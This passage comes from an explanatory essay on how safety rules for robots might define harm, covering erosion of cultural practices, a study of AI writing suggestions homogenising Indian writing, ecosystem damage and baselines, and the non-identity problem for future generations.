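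Kymlicka would protect a culture's continued existence, not any particular set of customs. French-speaking Quebec, for example, became much less religious in the 1960s, and its schools and politics changed greatly, but it still offered people a full life in French. He also distinguishes between protecting a minority from outside pressure, which he often supports, and letting it restrict its own members, which he generally opposes.

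Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher, doubts that people need a single culture. He thinks they need stories, roles and ideas, but can take these from many places, as people in large cities often do. He also warns that preserving a culture artificially can stop it from adapting, and cultures survive by adapting. In his view, a young woman who leaves her village's customs for a mixture of other influences hasn't necessarily lost anything she needed.

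Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, is more worried about power inside groups. Cultural groups form, split and merge, partly in response to the law. If the law gives a group rights over its culture, the people who already run the group may use them against members who want something different. Kukathas would rely instead on people's freedom to associate and to leave a group. Thomas and Bartolo raise a similar concern about governments, which might label their opponents' speech a societal harm to silence it.

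An extended rule would need to distinguish harm from change. Suppose people in a fishing village mend nets together on winter evenings and teach children old songs while they work. Then the boat owners buy a net-mending robot. A few years later, the gatherings have stopped and hardly any children know the songs.

One possible criterion is whether people lost the practice against their will. If the villagers were glad to be rid of a cold, tedious job, its loss looks like ordinary change. But each owner might sensibly buy the robot and still regret the end of the evenings, which no family could keep going alone. Anyone applying the criterion would therefore have to ask whether people wanted the result as well as whether they chose the robot.

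Members of a community may disagree about whether losing a custom harms them. When foot-binding died out in China, some families lost a custom they valued, but girls escaped a painful and disabling injury. A rule that followed only the wishes of the older generation would have protected the custom and allowed the injuries to continue.

Another criterion is whether people still have the means to pass the practice on. The villagers need singers who can teach, occasions for singing and children with time to learn. This criterion fits well with Kymlicka's view because it protects the next generation's opportunity to take up the songs while leaving them free to prefer something else. It may also be the easiest to measure, since somebody can count teachers, classes and pupils. But these counts would be only a proxy, because a school could still hold a weekly singing class after the songs had stopped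 mattering to anyone.

It also matters whether a loss can be reversed. People revived Hebrew as an everyday spoken language after many centuries, but they had a vast body of writing to work from. An unwritten language may leave too little behind for anyone to revive it after its last speaker dies. Mistakes are more serious when they can't be undone, but a permanent change isn't always a harm, and few people would want to bring back a practice like foot-binding.

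The village has the strongest complaint if most people wanted to keep the songs, nobody can now teach them, and no usable recordings remain. If only one of these is true, it is harder to judge how strong the complaint is.

### AI suggestions and Indian writing

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment on writing software with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in their own country since birth. The software was not a robot, but it affected how people expressed their culture without physically injuring anyone.

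Each person wrote four short texts in English: three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They could accept a suggestion by pressing a key or ignore it by continuing to type. The researchers did not tell the model to favour Western content, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi and the first festival was always Christmas.

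Agarwal and colleagues compared the texts using software that turns each one into a list of numbers representing its content and style. A higher similarity score means two texts are more alike. The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to predict whether an Indian or an American wrote each text.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
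| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses about the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses, leave requests only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The result for the leave requests is the most striking, because people had no need to mention Indian food or festivals in them. In the group with suggestions, the model did little better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right about 55% of the time. The suggestions seem to have affected how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, since errors did not fall significantly in the Indian texts.

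The content differed too. Without suggestions, one Indian participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while a participant with suggestions wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and happiness. Descriptions of biryani also lost regional details and gained words like "rich" and "aromatic".

The evidence for a shift towards American writing in particular is weaker. Suggestions also made Americans write more like one another, so part of the effect may be general blandness. When only the Indians had suggestions, their texts moved slightly closer to unaided American writing. The reverse effect, on Americans, was even smaller. The researchers also treated 6,960 comparisons as independent, although the same 118 people wrote all the texts, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

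People's choice of topics changed little. Three of the 24 Indians without suggestions wrote about Christmas, as did five of the 36 with suggestions. Sushi appeared in three Indian texts with suggestions and in none without, but Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

### Who loses when every user gains?

Each group saved more than a minute per text on average, and the time saved did not differ significantly between the two. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the Indian users still got a worse deal, because they accepted more suggestions and gained less speed from each one. That may be unfair, but they still wrote faster than they did without suggestions.

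An individual user might still lose something. A writer who cares about describing her own festival well may not notice that the suggestions are making her text more generic. Agarwal and colleagues go further and warn of cultural imperialism, feelings of inferiority and loss of identity, but their experiment didn't measure any of these. They also didn't ask participants whether they minded the change, and nobody's ability to write without suggestions was at risk after four short texts.

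The more plausible victims are other people. If millions of Indians wrote this way, readers would find fewer detailed accounts of Indian life in English, and children might learn less about their own festivals. Developers might then train new models on those texts, making later suggestions even more uniform. Each user's contribution would be tiny, as in other cases of accumulative harm. The experiment makes this outcome more believable but can't show that it will happen.

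Raz's approach explains how a developer could have a duty here even if no single user has much of a complaint, and without anyone having to prove that Indian culture itself is harmed. Many people share an interest in a varied written culture, and their combined interest might justify asking the developer to do something fairly undemanding. For example, Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting users provide samples of their own writing so that the software can follow their style.

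Turning this into a numerical limit would be risky. A rule could require the statistical model's guesses to remain as accurate with suggestions as without them. But a developer could meet that limit by filling every Indian user's text with Diwali, biryani and Bollywood, which would replace one stereotype with another. That would also poorly serve the three Indians who chose, without any prompting, to write about Christmas.

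## Can an ecosystem be harmed, and against what baseline?

An ecosystem consists of the living things in a place and the soil, water and air they depend on. Most of those living things are plants, microbes and small animals, which can't report harm the way villagers who lose their songs can. A rule to protect an ecosystem would have to specify why its condition matters and what counts as making it worse.

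### Three reasons to protect a marsh

Suppose a farm's drainage robots are about to dry out a marsh. One reason to stop them is that people depend on the marsh to hold back floodwater and give local fish a place to spawn. Another is that the herons and voles living there can suffer. Some people would add that the marsh matters in itself, so draining it would be wrong even if no person or animal were worse off.

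These reasons lead to different conclusions if the farm offers a substitute for the marsh. A flood barrier and a fish hatchery might satisfy people who only wanted dry cellars and fish. Moving the herons and voles to a similar marsh might satisfy someone who cared only about the animals. Neither would satisfy someone who thinks this marsh matters in itself.

Human dependence on ecosystems is the easiest reason to fit into a safety rule, since the victims are people. The case for animals rests on sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems* treats sentience as the most significant difference between individual animals and their ecosystems. On this view, damage to an ecosystem matters because of how it affects the animals.

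Protecting animals and protecting their ecosystem can require opposite actions. *Duties to Ecosystems* (Rolston, 1987) describes an outbreak of pinkeye among the bighorn sheep of Yellowstone. Park officials refused to treat the disease because they wanted to leave natural processes alone, and half the herd went blind and died of starvation or injury. A veterinary robot would have treated the sheep if its rule was to prevent animal suffering, but not if its rule was to leave the ecosystem undisturbed.

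### Leopold and his defenders

The idea that an ecosystem matters in itself owes much to Aldo Leopold, an American forester. *The Land Ethic* (Leopold, 1949) begins with Odysseus, who hanged a dozen slave girls when he came home from Troy. The Greeks saw nothing wrong with this because the girls were his property, and Leopold thought his own contemporaries saw land the same way. He wanted them to regard soils, waters, plants and animals as members of the community people belong to. He wrote that an act is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic ...", and wrong when it tends otherwise.

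Leopold didn't object to all change. He defined the health of land as its capacity for self-renewal. Western Europe had lost large animals and swampy forests since Caesar's time but had kept that capacity, since its soil was still fertile and its waters flowed normally. The American Southwest was losing it because grazing livestock had set off a decline through poorer and poorer grasses, with more erosion at each step. Leopold also concluded that land is more likely to adjust if people change it less violently.

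Leopold had reason to doubt that written rules were enough. In 1937 Wisconsin offered farmers free technical help and loaned machinery if their counties wrote their own land-use rules. Ten years later, no county had written any. The farmers had adopted the profitable practices but kept grazing cows on steep slopes. Leopold thought they first needed a conscience about land. For a robot, though, someone would have to define "integrity, stability, and beauty" in terms a machine could detect.

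The philosopher J. Baird Callicott became the land ethic's best-known defender. In *The land ethic*, he traces it to Darwin's account of morality. He argues that people evolved to feel loyalty towards the groups they belong to, and that they learn from ecology that they also belong to a community of living things. This argument doesn't require a marsh to have interests, but it may not persuade someone who feels no loyalty to marshes. Callicott admits that the land ethic is much more popular with conservationists than with philosophers. In a 1980 essay, he contrasted it sharply with the animal liberation movement. Critics charge that such an ethic sacrifices individuals to the whole, and Callicott has since repudiated many of that essay's conclusions.

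Holmes Rolston locates the value in the ecosystem itself rather than in human feelings about it. He concedes that an oak–hickory forest has no brain, genome or programme to carry out, and doesn't defend itself against injury as a blue jay does. But he thinks demanding these features is a category mistake, because it judges a community by the standards of an organism. For Rolston, a community is real if its organisation shapes its members, as a fox's place in the forest shapes the fox's body. Over evolutionary time, ecosystems have also produced more species and more complex ones. He calls the worth of this productive process *systemic value*, and says it is more than the sum of the organisms' values.

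Rolston also concedes that an ecosystem, though it has value in itself, doesn't seem to have any value *for* itself. If nothing is good or bad for a forest, it has no interests that cutting it down could set back. His argument may therefore show that people have a duty to preserve the forest without showing that anyone can harm it in Feinberg's sense.

### Do ecosystems have goals?

The philosopher Harley Cahen argued in the 1980s that ecosystems have no interests, because they have no goals. He distinguished goals from by-products. Plants close their pores in a drought, and they have that mechanism because it saves water, so saving water is a goal. A wood may keep the stream below it cool, but that is a by-product of each tree growing leaves for its own benefit.

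Cahen accepted that goals might give rise to interests, but he did not accept that by-products could. On his view, even a forest's recovery after a fire is a by-product of many plants and animals each pursuing their own ends. An ecosystem could have goals if natural selection had favoured some whole communities over others, but mainstream biology gave little support to the idea of such selection.

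John Basl made a recent version of this sceptical case in his 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*. Dunnington's review of the same title explains the argument. Basl argues that if something without feelings has a welfare, that welfare must come from purposes produced by natural selection. A heart's purpose, for example, is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping. Basl finds evidence that selection sometimes acts on groups of organisms, but none that it acts on ecosystems, so on his account ecosystems, unlike weeds, have no welfare.

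Basl adds that having a welfare doesn't make a thing matter morally. Designers select the parts of corkscrews and computers for a purpose, so these objects have a welfare too, but hardly anyone thinks people owe duties to a corkscrew. By the same reasoning, a robot sent to protect a coral reef would have a welfare even though the reef would not.

McShane (2019), in *Against etiological function accounts of interests*, rejects the link between a thing's history and what is good for it. She imagines a plant that evolved in a warm, moist climate, with pores that release a lot of water to keep it cool. If the climate turns cool and dry, the pores may keep doing what natural selection favoured, and the plant may die as a result. She also imagines a car with a button whose purpose is to blow it up. The explosion doesn't seem to benefit the car, even though the button is serving its purpose.

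Basl can answer that the pores have several nested purposes. They release water quickly in order to release a suitable amount, which helps the plant survive. McShane replies that this still leaves out new traits. A chance mutation that lets a plant survive in a dry climate seems good for the plant, even though no earlier generation had the trait.

Her examples concern plants and machines, but they also weaken the case against ecosystems having a good of their own. If a plant's evolutionary history doesn't settle what is good for it, the lack of such a history doesn't prove that nothing is good for a reef. Someone would still have to say what a reef's good consists of. McShane discusses an account by the philosopher Sune Holm that ties interests to self-maintenance, which resembles Leopold's idea of self-renewal. Flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves, and Holm accepts that they would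 have interests too, and that these interests need not matter morally.

A different challenge, which would exclude both plants and ecosystems, comes from Wayne Sumner's criticism of theories on which a thing can be well or badly off regardless of what it feels. *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities* (Dussault, 2018) examines how widely that criticism applies.

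The claim that ecosystems have interests is therefore unproven, although the best-known argument against it has a weak step. A safety rule can avoid this dispute by forbidding *damage*, meaning some specified change for the worse. ISO/IEC Guide 51 already does this by including damage to the environment in its definition of harm. The reason for the rule still affects what engineers should measure. They might measure how much floodwater a marsh holds if the rule is meant to protect people downstream, or count its species if the rule is meant to protect the marsh itself.

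### Worse than what?

Deciding whether an ecosystem has been damaged always means comparing its condition with some other state, called the *baseline*. Three obvious choices are the ecosystem's state at some past date, its state when the robot arrives, and the state it would have reached without the robot.

Suppose a meadow had 100 plant species in 1950 and has 60 when a mowing robot starts work there. Fertiliser from nearby farms is killing off the wild flowers, and botanists expect the meadow to lose two more species a year. Ten years after the robot starts, they count 50 species.

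| Baseline | Species in the baseline | Species found | Verdict on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meadow in 1950 | 100 | 50 | 50 species lost |
| The day the robot arrived | 60 | 50 | 10 species lost |
| The tenth year, without the robot | 40 | 50 | 10 species saved |

The same effect of a robot on a meadow can count as a disaster, a modest loss or a success, depending on the baseline. So that choice decides whether an engineer should switch the robot off or add another.

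Under the 1950 baseline, the robot is responsible for the loss of 40 species that vanished before it arrived. The date is also arbitrary. The same land may have been forest in 1750, and against that baseline the meadow itself would count as damage. As the climate warms, some of the plants of 1950 may no longer be able to live there. Still, a historical baseline has the advantage that it shows the whole decline, which the other two don't.

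The easiest baseline to establish is the meadow's state on the day the robot arrived, because a botanist can count the species. But using this baseline attributes every later change to the robot, which overstates the robot's harm in a declining meadow and understates it in a recovering one. If the meadow would have recovered from 60 species to 75 without the robot, a robot that holds it at 65 appears to have added five species when it has prevented ten from returning.

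The expected state without the robot is the only one of the three baselines that isolates the robot's own effect. Nobody can observe that state, so someone has to forecast it or find a similar place where no robot has worked. At the Pacific mining track, the undisturbed site and the photographs from before the test gave similar counts of larger animals, so the choice between them mattered little. It could matter a lot in a meadow that changes every year. Forecasts are also open to abuse. If the owner's consultant predicts that only 30 species would have survived without the robot, a robot that leaves 35 appears to have helped.

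Programmers who penalise machines for changing their surroundings have to choose between much the same baselines.

### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a mistake he called *shifting baseline syndrome*. Each generation of fisheries scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses from that point. The next generation did the same with the smaller stocks that remained, so the fish could nearly disappear without any one generation seeing more than a moderate decline.

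Leopold had noticed something similar on land. He wrote that tourists found the overgrazed Southwest colourful and charming, though it looked little like the country of 1848.

A safety rule could contain this mistake. Suppose a robot may not reduce the number of species in a meadow by more than 10%, and the owner replaces the robot every eight years. If a botanist surveys the meadow again to set the baseline for each new robot, the count could fall from 100 species to 90, then 81, 73, 66 and 60. The meadow would lose 40 species in forty years even though all five robots obeyed the rule. Keeping the first survey as a permanent baseline would prevent this but bring back the problems of a fixed historical date. A sensible rule might use two baselines: the state expected without the robot to judge each machine, and the state at a fixed date to limit the total loss.

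### How lawmakers define environmental damage

The European Union's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 requires businesses to prevent or repair certain kinds of environmental damage. It defines damage as a "measurable adverse change in a natural resource", or a measurable loss of what that resource provides to people or the rest of nature. The baseline is the condition that would have existed without the damage, estimated from the best information available. This is close to the baseline in the third row of the table.

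The directive is also limited to protected species and habitats, waters, and land. Damage to land counts only if contamination creates a significant risk to human health, which is close to a rule against injuring people. If heavy harvesting robots compacted the soil across a valley, the land would not qualify as damaged, because nothing had contaminated it and nobody was likely to fall ill.

Damage to species and habitats must have a significant adverse effect on "reaching or maintaining" a favourable conservation status. Assessors consider factors such as how many individuals there are, how rare they are and how well they can recover. They may disregard damage that will soon repair itself and changes smaller than normal natural fluctuations. If the invented meadow were a protected habitat, the robot that left 50 species instead of 40 would probably have done no damage. The robot that held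 a recovering meadow at 65 species instead of 75 might have, because "reaching" covers a blocked recovery.

A business that damages water or protected species and habitats must try to restore the baseline condition. If that takes years, it must also make up for what nature and the public lose in the meantime, such as by improving a habitat elsewhere. Public authorities enforce these duties, while some other legal systems appoint guardians to act for a particular river.

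A proposed definition of *ecocide* concerns much larger damage. In June 2021 a panel of legal experts convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaigning organisation, drafted it as an addition to the crimes that the International Criminal Court can try. Ecocide would mean unlawful or wanton acts by someone who knows that the acts are substantially likely to cause severe environmental damage that is either widespread or long-term, even if nobody is injured.

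The panel didn't specify a baseline. Severe damage involves "very serious adverse changes", and a court would have to decide what they were changes from. The panel defined long-term damage in terms of recovery, as damage that is irreversible or that nature can't repair within a reasonable time. This avoids some of the argument about the past, but recovery still means returning to an earlier or comparable state. The furrows in the Pacific seabed, which may take over 40,000 years to fill, would surely count as long-term damage. It is much less clear whether a track covering 0.4 square kilometres is severe damage.

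Lawful mining would be ecocide only if it were wanton, which the panel defined as showing reckless disregard for damage clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. A court would therefore have to weigh the damage to the seabed against the benefits of the cobalt and nickel. A robot engineer couldn't treat this definition as a constraint, because a constraint is a limit the machine may not exceed, whatever the benefit.

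The directive is closer to what an engineer needs because it calls for something measurable. But assessors can wait for a survey before deciding whether damage has occurred, whereas a robot would have to estimate the damage before acting.

### Robots that kill starfish

The crown-of-thorns starfish is native to Australia's Great Barrier Reef. An adult can eat up to ten square metres of coral a year. In small numbers the starfish may help the reef, because it tends to prefer fast-growing corals that crowd out the others. But during an outbreak, the starfish can strip a reef of most of its coral.

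De'ath and colleagues estimated in 2012 that living coral had fallen since 1985 from 28% to 13.8% of the surface of the reefs they studied. They attributed 42% of the loss to the starfish, 48% to tropical cyclones and 10% to bleaching, which happens when overheated corals lose the algae that feed them. The share due to bleaching would probably be larger now, because the reef has had several mass bleaching events since 2016.

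In 2015, engineers at Queensland University of Technology began testing COTSbot, an underwater robot that hunts the starfish. Software trained on thousands of images finds the starfish in the robot's camera images of the reef, and an arm injects each one with bile salts, which kill it. If the identification is uncertain, the robot can save the picture for a person to check. Divers already killed starfish by injection, but a robot can also work at night and in places that are dangerous for people. In 2018 the university launched RangerBot, a smaller and cheaper successor that can also monitor the reef's condition.

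A rule against injuring people would do little here except keep the needle away from divers. A rule against killing wild animals would prevent the robot from killing any starfish. A rule against damaging the reef would allow the killing during an outbreak, and might require it if the rule also had an inaction clause like the one in Asimov's First Law. Under that clause, a robot that had a full tank of bile salts but passed a thousand feeding starfish without injecting them would be allowing the reef to come to harm.

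The three reasons for protecting an ecosystem mostly favour keeping the coral in this case. Tour operators and fishing crews depend on living coral. Many fish shelter in it, and fish are more likely to be sentient than starfish, which have no brain. Leopold's maxim also supports keeping it. The conflict arises only if a rule protects every animal, sentient or not, without exceptions.

But protecting the reef doesn't justify killing every starfish, since the species belongs there. A rough calculation suggests where a limit might lie. Suppose coral covers a fifth of one hectare of reef, or 2,000 square metres, and would spread by 5% a year if no starfish ate it. The 100 square metres of new coral would feed about ten starfish that each eat ten square metres a year, so the coral would shrink if there were more starfish than that. The growth rate is invented and real rates vary from reef to reef,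 but a robot could follow a limit of this kind if somebody told it how much coral and how many starfish the area contained.

The choice of baseline affects even this limit. If the rule compared the reef with its state when the robot arrived, in the middle of an outbreak, the missing starfish would count as a change for the worse. A historical baseline depends on what causes the outbreaks, which marine scientists dispute. Fertiliser washing off farms may feed the starfish larvae, and fishing may remove the animals that eat them, but outbreaks may also have occurred before people did either. The robot is restoring an earlier state of the reef if people cause the outbreaks, but suppressing part of that state if they are natural. A comparison with similar reefs where nobody kills starfish avoids this difficulty, because the only test is whether the robot leaves more coral alive.

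Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser (2017) pointed out in *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots* that writers on robot ethics had given almost no attention to machines that protect and repair the environment. Scientists and engineers were already exploring ways to integrate robots into ecosystems. If a reef came to rely on robots for decades, a new outbreak would be expected without them. Even a badly run fleet would look good against that baseline, though cleaner rivers might have made the robots unnecessary.

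Robots can also help a reef without killing anything. The Queensland engineers adapted RangerBot to spread coral larvae over damaged areas. A rule protecting animals and a rule protecting the reef would both allow this. Spreading larvae doesn't replace killing starfish during an outbreak, though, because the starfish would eat the new coral too.

The conflict is greater when the animals can clearly suffer. On San Clemente Island, off California, feral goats were degrading the ecosystem and the authorities set out to eliminate them, a policy Rolston defends. A robot built to do the same work would kill mammals that feel pain and fear, and a rule based only on the condition of the island's plants would not count that suffering.

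## Can a harm count when its victims are not yet born?

A robot can damage a marsh or a reef long before the people who would have enjoyed it are born. Deciding whether the robot harms those people requires choosing a baseline, just as it does for an ecosystem. But the meadow would still exist if the mowing robot had never arrived, whereas the people might never have been born if the robot that did the damage hadn't existed.

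### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely accepted definition of harm, according to Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, is the *counterfactual comparative account*. On this account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. It fits well with Feinberg's idea of a setback to an interest, and it can be written as a formula:

harm = max(0, well-being without the act − well-being with the act)

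The "max" keeps the harm from falling below zero. If the act makes the person better off, the difference is a benefit.

Suppose a physiotherapy robot exercises a man's injured knee for three months. On an invented scale from 0 to 100, his well-being is 60 at the start and would have risen to 80 if he had only rested. The robot works the joint too hard, so he reaches only 70. The harm is 80 − 70 = 10, even though he is better off than when he started. If he had reached 85, the harm would be zero and the benefit would be 5.

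### Omissions and back-up causes

The formula gives strange results when somebody does nothing. In a standard example, Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the formula counts her decision as harm, though most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. The formula would also count a delivery robot as harming every stranger whose shopping it didn't stop to carry. A simple ban on harm would then be about as demanding as the inaction clause in Asimov's First Law.

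Richens and colleagues solve this by comparing the act with a *default action*, which may differ from case to case. Alice would normally keep her clubs, so keeping them is the default and does no harm. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead. On their definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

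- The person ends up below the default level.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They illustrate the default with a customer who leaves no tip. An American waiter depends on tips and nearly always gets one, so the customer harms him. The same customer does no harm in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

The two teams disagree about people who follow accepted practice. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues object that if the recommended drug is the default action, the doctor has done what the default required and so can't have harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues would compare the drug with no treatment, and that comparison does show harm. The same choice arises for robots. If "follow the safety standard" were the default action,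 a robot that met the standard could never count as harming anyone, whatever it did.

Back-up causes create a different problem. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that has to choose between bombing a refugee camp and bombing a camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees, but they would have died anyway, so it does no harm under the simple formula. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. A mining company could use the same reasoning as an excuse if a rival's ship was waiting to collect the same nodules.

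Beckers and colleagues deal with pre-emption by keeping some of the actual facts fixed while they imagine that the act did not happen. The rebels did not actually kill the refugees. If that fact stays fixed and the bombing is removed, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths and harmed them. Richens and colleagues get the same result by counting only the bombing's direct effect on the refugees and leaving out its effect on the rebels.

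Neither team accepts the other's method. Beckers and colleagues want a principled way to choose which effects to leave out. Richens and colleagues think the Beckers team's definition counts too many acts as harmful, because an act can cause a bad outcome without being harmful.

People can also agree on a definition and still disagree about a case. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds, but its designers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. The manufacturer considers only the fence and the collision, and concludes that choosing the lesser injury was justified. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and believes that he would then have escaped unhurt. Applying the formal definition shows that they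 disagree about what the car could have done, but it doesn't settle who is right.

### From one person to many

Harm must also be estimated before an act, when nobody knows the outcome. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

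Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues then subtract a penalty for harm from each treatment's expected benefit. The penalty is larger the more the decision-maker wants to avoid causing harm, and any penalty above zero favours Treatment 1.

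In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) get different figures for the same treatments, 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. They count everyone Treatment 2 kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. They also count patients who die after Treatment 1 but would have survived with Treatment 2. They consider giving no treatment a poor default, because a hospital that turned everyone away would then count as harming nobody. The same would be true of a rescue robot that was never deployed.

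The obvious way to measure harm to a whole population is to add up the harm to each person. Beckers and colleagues, who say their rivals do this, think a plain sum can be unfair, so they add a fixed penalty if any group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a set amount.

Suppose quarrying robots do one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a region of 100,000. The total harm is 1,000, and the average is 0.01 per person. If the victims are scattered across the region, no penalty is added. If they all live in one village of 2,000, the village's average is 0.5. If the allowed gap between averages is 0.1 and the penalty for exceeding it is 500 (both figures are invented), the total rises to 1,500.

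Someone has to list the protected groups in advance. If every available plan harms some listed group too much, the penalty applies to all of them and the comparison again depends on the plain sum. The method also still addresses collective harm in Smuha's sense, because it gives extra weight to harm concentrated in the village without treating the village itself as a victim.

All these calculations compare how a person fares with an act and without it. That becomes a problem when the person would never have been born without the act.

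### The valley that runs dry

Suppose that in 2030 a government sends thousands of robots to a dry valley to drill wells, dig canals and plant almond orchards. The wells draw on groundwater that takes thousands of years to refill. The government had considered a smaller project that would have made the water last indefinitely. For a century the valley prospers, but by 2150 the water has almost run out and residents get 30 litres each a day. Their lives are hard but still worth living. Under the smaller project, people in the valley would have had 100 litres each a day.

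Probably none of the residents in 2150 would have existed under the smaller project, which complicates the seemingly obvious claim that the large project harmed them. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child. The large project changed where people worked, whom they met and when they had children, and those changes multiplied with every generation.

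Much smaller policies can change who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission estimate that the Erasmus student-exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would probably never have existed otherwise.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this difficulty, the *non-identity problem*, central to the ethics of future generations. Suppose a woman living in the valley in 2150 has a well-being of 55. The formula requires her well-being without the project, but there is no such number because she would never have existed. Using zero would make the project appear to have benefited her by 55. If an act can be wrong only by making somebody worse off, it is hard to see what was wrong with draining the valley.

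The problem doesn't apply to every victim. A girl who is ten in 2030 may see her well fail when she is eighty, and she would have existed either way. Robots still pumping in 2100 can also harm people who are alive then. If a rule required the pumping to be reassessed every year, there would always be some people to protect. But each assessment would count only harm within the lifetimes of people already born, and it might be too late to save the water by the time that harm looked serious enough to stop the pumps.

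Some philosophers accept the conclusion that people whose existence depends on a policy can't have rights against those who chose it. Others, such as Rahul Kumar, argue that people alive now can violate future people's rights without harming them. Three other replies seem more useful for a safety rule based on harm.

### A minimum for everyone

Some philosophers, including Seana Shiffrin and Lukas Meyer, define harm by a *threshold*, a level of well-being below which nobody should fall. On this view, an act can harm a person by bringing them into existence below the threshold, even if they could never have been above it. We compare the person's well-being with the threshold, so we don't need to know how they would have fared otherwise.

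Suppose the threshold is 50 litres of clean water a day. The residents of 2150 get only 30, so the project harmed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, where some harm is unavoidable, an act counts as harm only if the agent failed to minimize it. If no plan could have provided 50 litres, a government that chose the best available plan would not have harmed anyone. In the valley, the smaller project would have provided 100 litres, so this exception doesn't apply.

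The woman in 2150 may be glad that she exists, and might forgive the planners for that reason. But she can value her life and still object that they knowingly left her without enough water.

A more serious weakness is that a threshold ignores losses above it. A thief who steals a rich man's convertible clearly harms him, even though the man remains far above any reasonable threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore combines the two accounts, so that an act harms someone if it leaves them either worse off than they would have been or below the threshold. This also suits ordinary compensation law because, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* explain, courts can compare a victim's position with what it would have been to decide what the victim is owed, even when the victim is still above the threshold.

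The combined account still does not cover some losses that affect people not yet born. If the project had left the residents with 60 litres instead of 30, they would be above the threshold, and there would be no earlier or alternative state in which the same people had 100. The project would then have caused no harm under either part of the definition, although the valley had lost 40 litres per person for no good reason.

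A threshold has a big advantage for engineers, though, because they can set it without predicting who will be born. Pumping robots could follow a rule to keep the groundwater above a certain depth, whoever lives in the valley. To write that rule, engineers would need to know how much water people need and how the groundwater behaves.

### Worse, but not worse for anyone

Another reply is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person. Parfit supported this with an example of two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. One tests pregnant women for a rare condition and treats the fetus. The other tests women before they conceive and asks those with the condition to delay conceiving for at least two months while they are treated. Both prevent the same disability in about the same number of children.

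If the government cancels the pregnancy tests, particular children will be worse off than they would have been. If it cancels the preconception tests instead, the disabled children could not have been born without the disability, because if their parents had waited, they would have had different children. Parfit thought this difference should not affect the government's choice, and that the two programmes were equally worthwhile. Many people would probably agree, which suggests that the comparative account of harm misses something important.

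According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, many philosophers responded by turning to *impersonal* theories. The standard example is total utilitarianism, under which people should produce as much well-being as possible, regardless of who enjoys it. If 10,000 people live in the valley in 2150 with a well-being of 55 each, the total is 550,000. If the smaller project would have led to 10,000 different people living there at 80 each, the total would have been 800,000, so the government made the worse choice.

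The result reverses if the almond boom attracts enough people. With 15,000 residents at 55 each, the total is 825,000, and draining the valley becomes the better choice even though everyone is worse off than the people who would have lived there instead. A robot following this principle might be allowed to use up a region's water if the population grew fast enough.

Parfit returned to the question in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), where he argued for principles that recognise "existential benefits", meaning that causing someone to exist can benefit them. On this view, the large project benefited the people of 2150, but the smaller one would have given other people a greater benefit. This keeps the focus on what acts do for people, though it doesn't by itself settle how to compare a large population with a small one.

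Impersonal principles can explain why draining the valley was wrong, but they don't identify anyone it harmed. They would support a rule against damage, like the rules that protect ecosystems, more easily than a rule against harm.

### Can the community be the victim?

The non-identity problem seems to disappear if the victim is the community. A football club can last for a century while all its players change, and a valley's community can do the same. The community of 2030 would have survived under either project, so we can compare its condition under the two. It has 30 litres per person where it could have had 100, so it is worse off.

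Treating the harm as a harm to the community works only if the community has an interest of its own, which individualists like Jan Narveson deny. On their view, harm to a community is just the sum of the harms to its members. Under the comparative account, none of the 10,000 residents of 2150 suffers a loss, so there is no harm to count.

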